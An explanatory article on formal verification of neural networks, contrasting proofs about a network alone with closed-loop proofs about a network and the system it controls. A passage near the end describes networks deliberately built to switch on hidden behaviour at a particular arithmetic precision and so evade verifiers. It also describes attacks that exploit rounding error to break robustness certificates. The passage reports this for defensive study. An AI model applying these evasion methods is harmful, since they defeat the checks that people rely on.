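# Verifying a neural network by itself and verifying the whole system around it

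## What a proof about a network says, and what a proof about a system says

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network will behave. Much of the demand for it comes from machines that could hurt someone. Engineers train networks to control a car's distance from the car ahead, advise pilots and set drug doses. A proof can cover every input to such a network, while testing always leaves infinitely many unchecked.

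Verification can mean proving either of two kinds of statement. The first is about the network alone, for example that its output has a certain property for every input in a certain range. The second is about the whole system that contains the network, for example that a car controlled by the network keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. Either can be true while the other is false, so the second is not just a bigger version of the first. A machine whose whole state is a single number is enough to show this, once a few terms are defined.

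### The network as a function

After training, a network is a fixed function N that turns one list of numbers into another. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of learned weights, adds learned offsets, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put the verification problem in one line, which in this notation reads:

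x ∈ X ⇒ N(x) ∈ Y

A proof about a network shows that whenever the input lies in a set X (the precondition), the output lies in a set Y (the postcondition). Together, the two sets form a specification, the exact statement to be proved. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and Y every output in which the right label scores highest. For a controller, the sets have a physical meaning. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the field's oldest benchmark, a family of aircraft collision avoidance networks. One property rules out the output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

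Proving a statement of this form is called network-level, or open-loop, verification. The formula does not describe what happens after the network produces its output.

A verifier, a program that attempts such proofs, may return "holds", an input that breaks the property (a counterexample), or no answer. It is *sound* if it never returns "holds" for a false property, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a genuine counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that penalize wrong answers heavily. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for running out of time, and loses 150 for an incorrect result.

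Incomplete tools exist because exact answers take a lot of computation. According to *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022), the exact output set of a relu network can, in the worst case, consist of 2^v separate pieces, where v is the number of neurons. So most tools compute an over-approximation, a set with a simpler shape that is guaranteed to contain every true output. If this larger set fits inside Y, so does the true one, but if part of it lies outside Y, the result is inconclusive because that part may contain no true outputs. The tool can then split the input range into smaller pieces and try again on each, which is one way the leading verifiers recover completeness.

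### The network in a loop

A controller's output changes the situation from which its next input comes. Control engineers call the thing under control the *plant*, and describe it by an equation of motion:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is the state (positions, speeds, angles), u is the command, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. At fixed intervals, the network receives the current state and computes u = N(x), and the plant runs on that command until the next update. Closed-loop verification proves a property of the network and plant together over time.

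*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the yearly competition for closed-loop tools. A car follows another car, and a network sets the following car's acceleration ten times a second. The car in front brakes suddenly. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above a fixed margin of 10 plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, for every starting position and speed within stated ranges. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved that this requirement holds.

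The proof uses the *reachable set*, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time, from any allowed starting state and under any allowed disturbance. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe. Some specifications also require every run to reach a goal region, as in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). The length of time the proof covers is its *horizon*. The proof for the car covers only the first five seconds.

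Nobody can compute the exact reachable set for nonlinear plants in general, so closed-loop tools also enclose it in an over-approximation. Kochdumper's group do this one clock tick at a time. They pass the current set of states through the network to get the set of possible commands, pair states with commands, push the pairs through the plant's equations until the next tick, and start again from the result. The soundness argument is the same as before. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, neither does the true reachable set. But each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, including any slack it already contains.

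Many engineers use *falsification* instead of proof, searching for a run that violates the specification. The Stanford AI Lab describes the usual set-up as a simulator plus an adversary that perturbs the environment, for instance with sensor noise, bad weather or the behaviour of other road users, until the system fails. One failing run refutes a claim of safety, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds none does not prove the claim.

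### One plant, two controllers

Take a plant with one number for a state and time in whole steps:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

The variable x can represent a cart's distance from a mark on the floor, and u the push the cart gets at each step. The cart moves only when pushed and there is no disturbance, so this is about the simplest case of the discrete-time systems that Akinwande's group study.

The network-level specification is "always push towards zero", meaning that u has the opposite sign to x whenever x is not zero. The closed-loop specification is "from any start with |x| at most 1, |x| never exceeds 1".

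Controller A is u = −2.5x. It satisfies the network-level specification for every input there is, and a verifier would prove it at once. Controller B is

u = −0.5x + 1.5 relu(x − 2) − 1.5 relu(−x − 2)

Between −2 and 2 both relu terms are zero and B is simply −0.5x. Above 2 the formula becomes x − 3, which turns positive once x passes 3, and below −3 the mirror image happens. At x = 4, for instance, B pushes by +1, away from the mark. A verifier would return that input as a counterexample, and it would be right. Here is what each controller does from a start at 1:

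| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 1 | −1.5 | 2.25 | −3.375 |
| Controller B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A pushes the right way every time and too hard every time, so the cart overshoots by half as much again at each step. After ten steps it is more than 57 units away. B halves the distance at each step from any start with |x| at most 1, and so it never gets anywhere near the inputs on which it misbehaves. The controller with the network-level proof is dangerous and the one with the counterexample is safe. (A careless tester could miss this. Started at exactly 0, A sits there forever.)

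One could fairly object that "push towards zero" was the wrong property to prove. A better one is "whenever |x| is at most 1, x + u lies between −1 and 1", which also concerns only the network's input and output. B satisfies it and A does not. Together with the plant's equation, it proves safety over an infinite horizon, because any state in the band is still in the band one step later, and so after every later step. But nobody could have chosen this property without knowing the equation. If the plant had been x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.4u(k), controller A would have reached zero in a single step.

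An *invariant* is a set that the system can never leave, and using one is the usual way to get a proof without a time limit. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, use one for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. They show that if the concentration is below the limit when the network picks a dose, it stays below the limit even at the new dose's peak, and they extend this by induction to any number of doses. They used a proof assistant because closed-loop tools that propagate sets forward step by step accumulate error and so cannot handle unbounded time horizons.

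The toy plant shows where such error can come from. Suppose a tool adds the range of x, [−1, 1], to the range of B's command, [−0.5, 0.5]. It gets [−1.5, 1.5], which overlaps the unsafe states, although the true reachable set is [−0.5, 0.5]. The sum counts the pair x = 1 and u = +0.5, which B never produces. The tool is still sound, because it has proved nothing false, but it cannot finish the proof. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, warned that simply combining a network tool with a plant tool leads to severe overestimates. Losing the link between state and command is one cause. Cutting [−1, 1] into four equal pieces narrows the result to [−0.75, 0.75], which is enough to finish the proof.

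Larger systems can be harder to verify. In the 2026 competition, CORA got no result on a spacecraft that must keep its speed under a limit for 40 seconds while it approaches another. Simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew too large to give a result.

### What the larger proof has to assume

The closed-loop proof about B includes time and physics, which the network-level proof leaves out, so it holds only if the physics is right. If the cart responded five times as strongly to each push, then under B, a cart starting at 1 would end up jumping between −1.5 and 2.25 forever. Even with the original plant, a cart kicked to x = 4, outside the allowed starting range, moves steadily further from zero, through 5, 7 and 11. The network-level result that A always pushes towards zero is weaker, but it requires fewer assumptions and remains true however the plant changes.

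The proof also has to assume a bound on the sensor's error. If B receives a reading that is off by at most 1 in either direction, the cart still stays within the band, and one can prove this by adding the error to the equation. If the reading is always 2 too high, the cart goes from 0 to −1 to −1.5 and leaves the band. The data sheet for a position gauge may give such a bound, but finding one for a camera is much harder. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) listed realistic perception from camera and lidar data among the key open issues.

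The loop can also include people. In a closed-loop version of the aircraft problem, with an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved safety for a pilot who always picks the middle one of the allowed accelerations and found a violation for one who picks the worst. In the vancomycin study, the plant is a human body. The model treats the body as one well-mixed volume that clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration, and it requires doses far enough apart for each to peak before the next. Sirman's group acknowledge that more accurate models exist and say they chose a simple one to keep the proof tractable.

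Both kinds of proof rely on assumptions about software, and a proof about the whole system relies on more of them. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses rounded ones. Ladner's group concede that whether an input very close to a property's boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the details of execution. Cordeiro's group add that the verifier examines a translated copy of the network, and that the network usually sits inside a larger program with its own specification. That program turns measurements into the network's inputs and the network's outputs into commands. A mistake in it can make the system fail even if the theorem about the network still holds.

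### Where people come down

There is still a case for verifying the network by itself. The question is precise, the formats are standard, and the network's designer can answer it without a model of the network's environment. Liu's group left closed-loop safety out of their survey, and the larger of the two competitions covers only networks in isolation.

Others think a proof about the network alone is not enough. The Manzanas Lopez group said in 2019 that controllers have to be verified together with the plants they control. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) likewise says that a safety argument requires reasoning about the controller and its environment together over time.

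A third camp would split the work. A *contract* is a property required of the network that, together with stated assumptions about everything else, implies the system is safe. The band property for controller B is a very small contract. A *runtime guard* is a simple mechanism that checks each output during operation and blocks, alters or replaces any that would break a rule.

Some researchers doubt that proofs can cover open environments at all. Every closed-loop result above depends on equations that describe the plant, and nobody has written such equations for a city street. Nobody has written them for a language-model agent either. This is a large language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that read and change its environment, so its plant is a file system, a set of websites and the people who answer its emails. Research on such settings tends to search for failures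 instead. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* takes the controller as given and looks for runs that violate the specification, which are harder to find when the controller is better trained.

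## The case for verifying the network by itself

People who verify networks in isolation can accept that controller A, in the cart example, passed its check and was dangerous. They argue that a network, unlike most of the system around it, has a complete description, because its weights are stored in a file that fixes the function it computes. Models of a car's tyres or a patient's kidneys are fitted to data and can be wrong, but a proof about the network alone does not depend on them.

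One proof also serves every system that contains the network. If a van and a bus use the same network to recognise stop signs, one theorem about the network covers both, while two closed-loop proofs would need two sets of equations. Closed-loop researchers also use methods that others developed for networks alone. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, build their closed-loop verifier on bounding and splitting techniques of this kind. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the team behind α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier, has used it on *Lyapunov functions*. A Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number that must fall as the system runs, which proves that the system settles down. Once someone has written the plant's equation into this condition, a network verifier can check it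 as a statement about inputs and outputs.

A designer can also run the check as soon as training ends, before anyone has built a vehicle or a simulator. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance and found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table it would replace. Simulations had already shown signs of the fault, the counterexample confirmed it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

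The tool also needs no human guidance once the user supplies a network, a property and a time limit. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the best tools can handle more than a million neurons for some properties. The controllers in closed-loop proofs are generally much simpler, with a few plain layers.

### Why the problem is hard

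A relu neuron has two modes, *active* when its input is positive and *inactive* when it is not. If the mode of every neuron is fixed, the network becomes a single linear formula. The simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, can then decide whether any input breaks the property. But n neurons allow 2^n combinations of modes, and each of the aircraft networks has 300 relu neurons, which allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

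A cleverer algorithm probably cannot avoid this in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a relu network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because it only requires running the network on it. But an algorithm that could always quickly find a counterexample, or show that none exists, would also quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

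The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not q" becomes 1 − q. The clause then becomes

y = 1 − relu(1 − (p + (1 − q) + r))

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The relu stops y from rising above 1 when two or three are true. Add up the y values of all the clauses and ask whether the total can equal the number of clauses. Any input that achieves this solves the puzzle, so a fast network verifier would be a fast puzzle solver.

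This leaves a gap, because a network's inputs can be fractions. With p = 0.5, the clauses "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p" would both count as true. The paper adds a small circuit to force each input close to 0 or 1, but the printed version outputs 0 at 0.5, which the paper's constraint allows. A simple fix is to require relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) to be zero, since between 0 and 1 this expression is zero only at the two ends. With this change, the theorem still holds.

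Reluplex, the algorithm in the same paper, is designed to avoid checking most of the 2^n cases. It treats each relu neuron as two variables, the value going in and the value coming out, which can temporarily break the relu rule. The paper works through a tiny network with two hidden neurons, whose output equals its input when the input is between 0 and 1. The task is to find out whether an input in that range can give an output of at least 0.5. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which forces the first neuron's outgoing value up to 0.5. That neuron's incoming value is still 0, which breaks the relu rule, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too, and the network's input with it. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and puts out 0, as it should. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has shown that an input of 0.5 works without having to fix either neuron's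 mode in advance.

In harder cases Reluplex guesses, but only after repairing the same neuron five times, and it backtracks when a guess leads to a contradiction. The solvers were tested on eight simple queries about the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex answered each query within 93 seconds, while the best of the general-purpose solvers answered only three.

### Bounding the output

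Most of today's leading verifiers spend their time computing bounds instead. Their methods differ in how much each one remembers about where a number came from, and a network with two neurons is enough to show the difference:

u = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

This function outputs 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. For x in [−1, 2], the true range of the output u is [0, 1]. The property to prove is that u is at least −0.5.

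*Interval arithmetic* tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Here relu(x) lies in [0, 2] and relu(x − 1) in [0, 1], so the difference lies in [−1, 2], which is too loose a bound to prove the property. The lower bound of −1 combines relu(x) = 0 with relu(x − 1) = 1, but no x gives both.

*Linear bound propagation*, the method of CROWN and its successors, keeps x in the formulas. It traps each relu between two straight lines. On this range relu(x − 1) never rises above the line (x + 1)/3, which joins its values at the two ends. And relu(x) never falls below the line αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Therefore

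u ≥ αx − (x + 1)/3

The verifier can choose the slope α. A common rule sets it to 1 when the neuron's range extends further above zero than below, as it does here, but this gives a bound of −1, no better than before. With α = 1/3, the x terms cancel and u ≥ −1/3 everywhere, which proves the property. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for this tuning. Kaulen and colleagues describe how the program adjusts such slopes on graphics processors by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks.

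A *zonotope* is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by its own multiplier between −1 and 1. Quantities that depend on the same input share a multiplier, so some of the error cancels when one is subtracted from another. Each relu whose mode is uncertain adds a new multiplier to account for the uncertainty. With the usual enclosure, the lower bound for the example is −2/3. CORA, the tool from the closed-loop car example, and the French verifier PyRAT both propagate zonotopes.

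*Star sets* go further by letting the multipliers satisfy any list of linear inequalities, so they can describe shapes with corners cut off. The tools nnenum and NNV use them. A star-set tool can enclose each uncertain relu in a triangle, which gives −1/3 here, or it can cut the set wherever a relu changes mode and follow every piece. In the example, the pieces are the point 0, the interval [0, 1] and the point 1. Cutting gives an exact answer, but the number of pieces can double with every neuron.

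| Method | Lower bound on u | Proves u ≥ −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 | no |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | −1 | no |
| Zonotope | −2/3 | no |
| Linear bounds, slope 1/3 | −1/3 | yes |
| Star set with triangles | −1/3 | yes |
| Intervals, after a split at x = 1 | 0 | yes |
| Exact star sets | 0 | yes |

### Branch and bound

The split in the table uses the crudest arithmetic of all. On [−1, 1] the second relu is always 0, so u = relu(x), which is at least 0. On [1, 2] the first relu is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so u is again at least 0. The two intervals cover the whole range, so u is at least 0 on all of [−1, 2].

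*Branch and bound* splits the problem into pieces and checks each one. The verifier bounds the network's output on a piece and drops the piece if the bound proves the property there. If it finds a counterexample, it stops. Otherwise, it splits the piece and checks the new pieces the same way, until none are left. The original problem has a counterexample exactly when at least one piece does, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains.

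A verifier can split the input range, or it can split a neuron into an active case and an inactive case. In the example, both methods give the same split because the second neuron changes mode at x = 1. Splitting the input range is usually impractical for an image with thousands of pixels, so tools split neurons instead. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the technique for including assumptions such as "this neuron is active" in the linear bounds.

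The number of pieces can double at every level, so a bad early split adds a lot of work. Most verifiers choose splits with a quick score, but the program in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) spends more time on the choice. It picks some ten or fifteen promising neurons, tries a split on each, splits again inside both halves and measures the progress. It then undoes the trial splits and splits on the best candidate. In one version, a split scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1) if it settles the modes of *a* other neurons in one half and *b* in the other. Settling nine and one scores 0.8, while settling five and five scores 2.3. The formula favours balance because the verifier has to finish both halves. The program uses this lookahead only near the top of the tree, then goes back to a quick score.

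In by far the best result, this raised the number of problems that the verifier Marabou solved within half an hour from 30 to 47, on a set of 235. On some sets of digit-recognition problems, Marabou solved slightly fewer than before. With the method, α,β-CROWN, which already looked one split ahead, solved 619 problems instead of 617 and ran 15 to 24% faster on the proofs that needed splitting. The extra computation slowed one easy problem from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, but the method cut the time for one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66.

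Other recent gains come from different parts of the loop. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) removes regions that cannot contain a counterexample before the verifier splits again, which more than halved the running time on Lyapunov functions. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) searches each path of the tree for the point where proofs start to succeed, which cut average time by 17 to 30% on 500 image problems. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) tightens the bounds enough to beat strong branch-and-bound verifiers on its own benchmarks without splitting. The problem is still NP-complete and the worst case has not improved, but verifiers can now solve more of the problems people pose within the time limit.

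### What people ask verifiers to prove

The most common property is *robustness*, the one in the earlier photograph example. A network is robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input within some small distance ε of x. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any one pixel. A benchmark typically checks robustness at many photographs.

For a network that gives advice, a natural property to verify is an ordering of the outputs, such as the "clear of conflict" rule for the aircraft networks. Another is *monotonicity*, such as the requirement that a higher closing speed never leads to gentler braking. Monotonicity compares two inputs, so the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network. Katz and colleagues used two copies to check robustness over all inputs at once, but this doubled the number of neurons, and they managed it only for small networks.

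A sceptic will notice that all of these are easy to write down. Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so nobody proves that a network recognises pedestrians. People instead prove that it gives the same answer for every image within 0.1 of a particular photograph, because that set takes one line to define. Nearly every picture the camera will take, including one of a pedestrian in fog, lies outside all such sets. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) partly concedes the point, explaining that the field focuses on image classification because correctness is easier to define there.

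The usual reply is that evidence about a part still counts in a larger argument. A steelworks tests bolts without a model of the bridge, and the bridge's designer relies on the results. Similarly, if a camera's noise never exceeds ε, a robustness proof for a photograph shows that noise alone cannot change its label, and whoever writes the safety argument can then consider fog. But someone still has to state the link between the property and the system. For the bolts, that link is the load they have to carry, which the steelworks knows. For the cart, the band property had such a link to safety, but "push towards zero" did not.

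Luo and Liu show one way to tie a proof about a network more closely to the task that uses its output, while still verifying only the network. Their networks mark keypoints on an object, such as a parked aircraft, which other software can use to work out how the object is positioned. Earlier work checked each keypoint separately. Luo and Liu instead describe which combinations of errors the later task can tolerate, and prove that the network's errors, taken together, stay within that set. They enclose the network's possible outputs in a zonotope and search it for one whose errors fall outside the set. If they find none, the network is robust; otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the zonotope over-approximates the outputs and may contain some the network can't produce. Under strict tolerances, this method still proved robustness where the separate checks failed.

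### When a proof is wrong

Designers prove that a verification algorithm is sound, but the program that implements it can still contain bugs. To look for such bugs, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that standard searches fail to find. Both α,β-CROWN and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, reported some properties as proved even though the planted counterexamples made them false. The two tools shared a library that mishandled a layer that averages patches of an image, because it treated the patches as always sitting edge to edge. Comparing the two tools' results could easily have missed the bug. The library's developers have since fixed it.

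The gap between exact and rounded arithmetic is harder to fix. Manino and colleagues give the example of x/(1 + |x|), a function some networks use in place of relu. In exact arithmetic, it never falls as x rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 when x is roughly three millionths larger. A correct proof that the formula is monotonic would therefore not hold for the code.

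In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point errors to refute robustness proofs. They darkened a photograph until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just prove the network robust around it. Then they found the nearby image that came closest to changing the label and randomly shifted its pixels by about two ten-millionths to try to make the running network assign a different label. They tried this on 64 photographs with five ways of running the network and refuted the proof in 82 of the 320 cases. The same attack did not work against CROWN, because its bounds were too loose to prove any of the borderline digit images robust.

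Loose bounds make false certificates from rounding errors less likely, but don't rule them out. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that checks whether the right label's lead over its rivals at x is bigger than any change possible within distance ε. The certifier has its own formal proof of correctness and computes in exact fractions. On three normally trained networks, Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual radii. He did find some at radii of about two millionths or less, which hardly matter in practice. Then he added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and subtracted the effect again at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the rounding errors grew about a million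 times larger, and at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates became false. Murray's own method also bounds the rounding error and requires the lead to be large enough to cover it too, which rules out few certificates on most of the networks he tried.

So the danger comes mainly from people who tamper with the weights. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different computers. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 because rounding removes the 1, while in 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. A neuron that computes this sum can detect the precision and switch on hidden behaviour. One such network recognised digits with 98.11% accuracy at one precision and 0.11% at the other, and all ten verifier set-ups in the test failed to detect the hidden behaviour. Another network switched between the same two accuracies depending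 on whether it received images one at a time or ten at a time on a graphics processor, and every verifier detected it.

These attacks show that a network-level proof needs a model of the computer, even if it needs no model of the world. Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier would have to know the precision and the order of operations, and that hardware which always adds in the same order would make this much easier. Those facts are far easier to establish than how a kidney clears a drug. A more direct approach is to verify the network's code, including its rounding, with general software verification tools, but these tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 small programs and full networks, and on average the tools gave the right verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%. Closed-loop proofs have the same problem, because they pass their sets of states through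 the same network, which rounds in the same way when it is used.

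## The case for verifying the network together with what it controls

Whether two cars collide depends on where they are, how fast they are moving and how well their brakes work. A network that labels pictures outputs none of these, so nobody can write "no collision" as a condition on its output alone. People who want to verify the whole system conclude that the proof has to cover the car as well as the network.

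In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue that a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. They doubt that anyone can write down that property for a network that tells people from other objects. One alternative is to prove robustness around single photographs, but they prefer to specify the behaviour of the whole car, and suggest that a formal specification of the network "may be unnecessary" if engineers do so. For example, engineers can state in one line that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object, without mentioning any learned component. Wing, in *Trustworthy AI*, likewise wants a proof about the car among its traffic, roads and pedestrians, with the vision network as one part of the car. Seshia and colleagues still see a use for a rough specification of the network, mainly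 for testing it.

### Errors that do no harm

A network-level check counts every wrong label as a failure, even if the label makes no difference to what a car using the network does. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) shows how to find the wrong labels that affect the car's behaviour. Its main example is a simulated emergency braking system that measures distance by radar up to 30 metres and relies on a camera and an image classifier beyond that. The specification is that the car never hits a stationary car ahead.

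There are too many possible pictures to search, so the first step leaves them out. It simulates the car from many starting speeds and distances, once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. If the car stops in time even with the always-wrong classifier, no classifier error can cause a crash from that start. If it crashes even with the always-right one, the fault lies elsewhere in the system. The remaining starts, which are safe with the always-right classifier and unsafe with the always-wrong one, are called the region of uncertainty. A second program looks for pictures that the real classifier gets wrong, but only for those starts. It varies road conditions such as the other car's position and the brightness, and the simulator then checks whether each error leads to a crash.

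At 25 miles per hour, AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, caused a crash by missing a car 40 metres away. At the same speed, an error at 45 metres was harmless, and the car never came closer than 7.67 metres. Another classifier, Inception-v3, mislabelled one picture but labelled the neighbouring ones correctly. A robustness check of that neighbourhood would report a fault. But the car in the picture was 4.88 metres away, where the system doesn't use the camera, so the error had no effect on the system's behaviour.

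This is falsification, so finding no crash does not prove the system safe, though Dreossi and colleagues point out that a verifier could divide the work in the same way. In a second simulator, where a network with 95% accuracy had to spot cows on the road, most of the misclassified pictures they tried led to a collision. Whether an error is harmless also depends on the rest of the car, so an error that used to be harmless may cause a crash if someone fits a radar with a shorter range. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) extends the approach to training by proposing to retrain networks on the errors that affect the system around them.

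### One control cycle

When the state is a short list of numbers and the plant has known equations, closed-loop tools can attempt a proof. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) describes an early method that alternates between computing the network's possible outputs and the plant's possible states. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) gives a more precise version, implemented in the open-source toolbox JuliaReach.

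One example is a simple vehicle whose state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. A network with 500 neurons sets the vehicle's acceleration and turning rate five times a second. The vehicle starts somewhere in a small box, and the claim is that it will be inside a small target region after ten seconds, or fifty control cycles.

At the start of a cycle, the tool has a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in. It encloses this set in a zonotope, the shape its network method accepts, and pushes the zonotope through the network layer by layer. The result contains every command the network could give. The tool then adds the commands to the state as two extra variables that stay constant, because the real controller holds each command until the next tick. Next it encloses the motion of this enlarged state throughout the following 0.2 seconds, since a vehicle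 could enter an unsafe region and leave it before the next tick. Finally, the tool keeps the set of states at the end of the period, drops the old commands and starts again.

The cycle also includes the small calculations before and after the network, which a network-level proof leaves out. In this example, the system subtracts 20 from each output before using it as a command.

### Losing the link between state and command

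As in the cart example, such a tool loses the link between state and command if it simply connects a network verifier to a plant verifier and passes ranges of numbers between them. Under u = −0.5x, adding the states in [−1, 1] to the commands in [−0.5, 0.5] gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The next cycle starts from that larger set, so the enclosure grows by half at every step, even though the true set halves.

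The controller u = +0.5x pushes the cart away from the mark, but its commands over [−1, 1] also fill the range [−0.5, 0.5]. For this controller, the bound [−1.5, 1.5] is exact. A tool that keeps only the range of commands cannot distinguish the two controllers, so its bound has to hold for both.

The remedy is to keep u as an expression in x. Then x + u = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, and the next set is exactly [−0.5, 0.5]. A real network is rarely linear, so a tool might use u = −0.5x + e, where e lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and covers the difference between the line and the network. If the current set reaches a distance r from zero, the next one reaches 0.5r + 0.1. Over repeated steps this distance approaches 0.2, so the set stays bounded but doesn't shrink to zero.

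| Distance from zero after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True set | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Ranges added separately | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 5.06 | 57.7 |
| u = −0.5x + e | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

When a plant moves in discrete steps, a network verifier can check the plant and its controller together directly. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) combines the controller N and the plant f into one function, g(x) = f(x, N(x)), and the verifier computes bounds on g.

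With several state variables, a tool can also lose the links between them. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool draws an upright square around the result every time. Each new square is about 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the original square is back where it started, but the tool's square is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*, and Schilling and colleagues use the same name for the error that builds up when a tool repeatedly converts between kinds of set.

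### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval that covers whatever the polynomial gets wrong. Here is one from Schilling and colleagues:

(−0.5x² + 2x)t + x + [−0.1, 0.1]

The variable x, between −1 and 1, identifies a starting state, and t, between 0 and 1, is time. At t = 0 the formula gives x, and at t = 1 it gives −0.5x² + 3x, each give or take 0.1. The formula therefore encloses every run at every moment and also shows where each starting state leads. To get such a formula, a tool expands the solution of the plant's equation as a Taylor series, cuts the series off at some order and bounds the remainder with interval arithmetic.

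The network method in JuliaReach can't take a curved set, so the tool simplifies it by keeping the linear part and putting a box around everything else. At t = 1, the term −0.5x² lies between −0.5 and 0, so the tool replaces it with −0.25 ± 0.25. Adding the original error gives 3x − 0.25 ± 0.35, which has a range of [−3.6, 3.1], compared with [−3.6, 2.6] for the Taylor model. Only the network gets this simplified set. The plant analysis continues from the original Taylor model of the states and replaces just the commands, which preserves most of the links from one cycle to the next. If the whole analysis continued from the simplified set, such losses would accumulate over fifty cycles.

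CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which can bend because they also allow powers and products of a zonotope's multipliers, as in this example from Kochdumper and colleagues:

(4, 4) + (2, 0)a + (1, 2)b + (2, 2)a³b + (1, 0)c

A simpler case is the curve of points (a, a²) for a from −1 to 1, which a polynomial zonotope can describe exactly. An ordinary zonotope is convex, so if it contains both ends of the curve, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), it must also contain their midpoint, (0, 1), which is well away from the curve.

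Curved sets also help inside the network. Suppose the input z of a relu neuron lies between −1 and 1. The usual zonotope method bounds the neuron's output between the lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. Kochdumper and colleagues can instead use the parabola (z + 1)²/4, which on this range is never below the relu and never more than 0.25 above it. This makes the band half as thick, and a polynomial zonotope can be mapped through a parabola without further error. But the set's description gets longer with every layer, so for deep networks the tool has to shorten it now and then, which makes the set larger again.

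### Other routes around the loop

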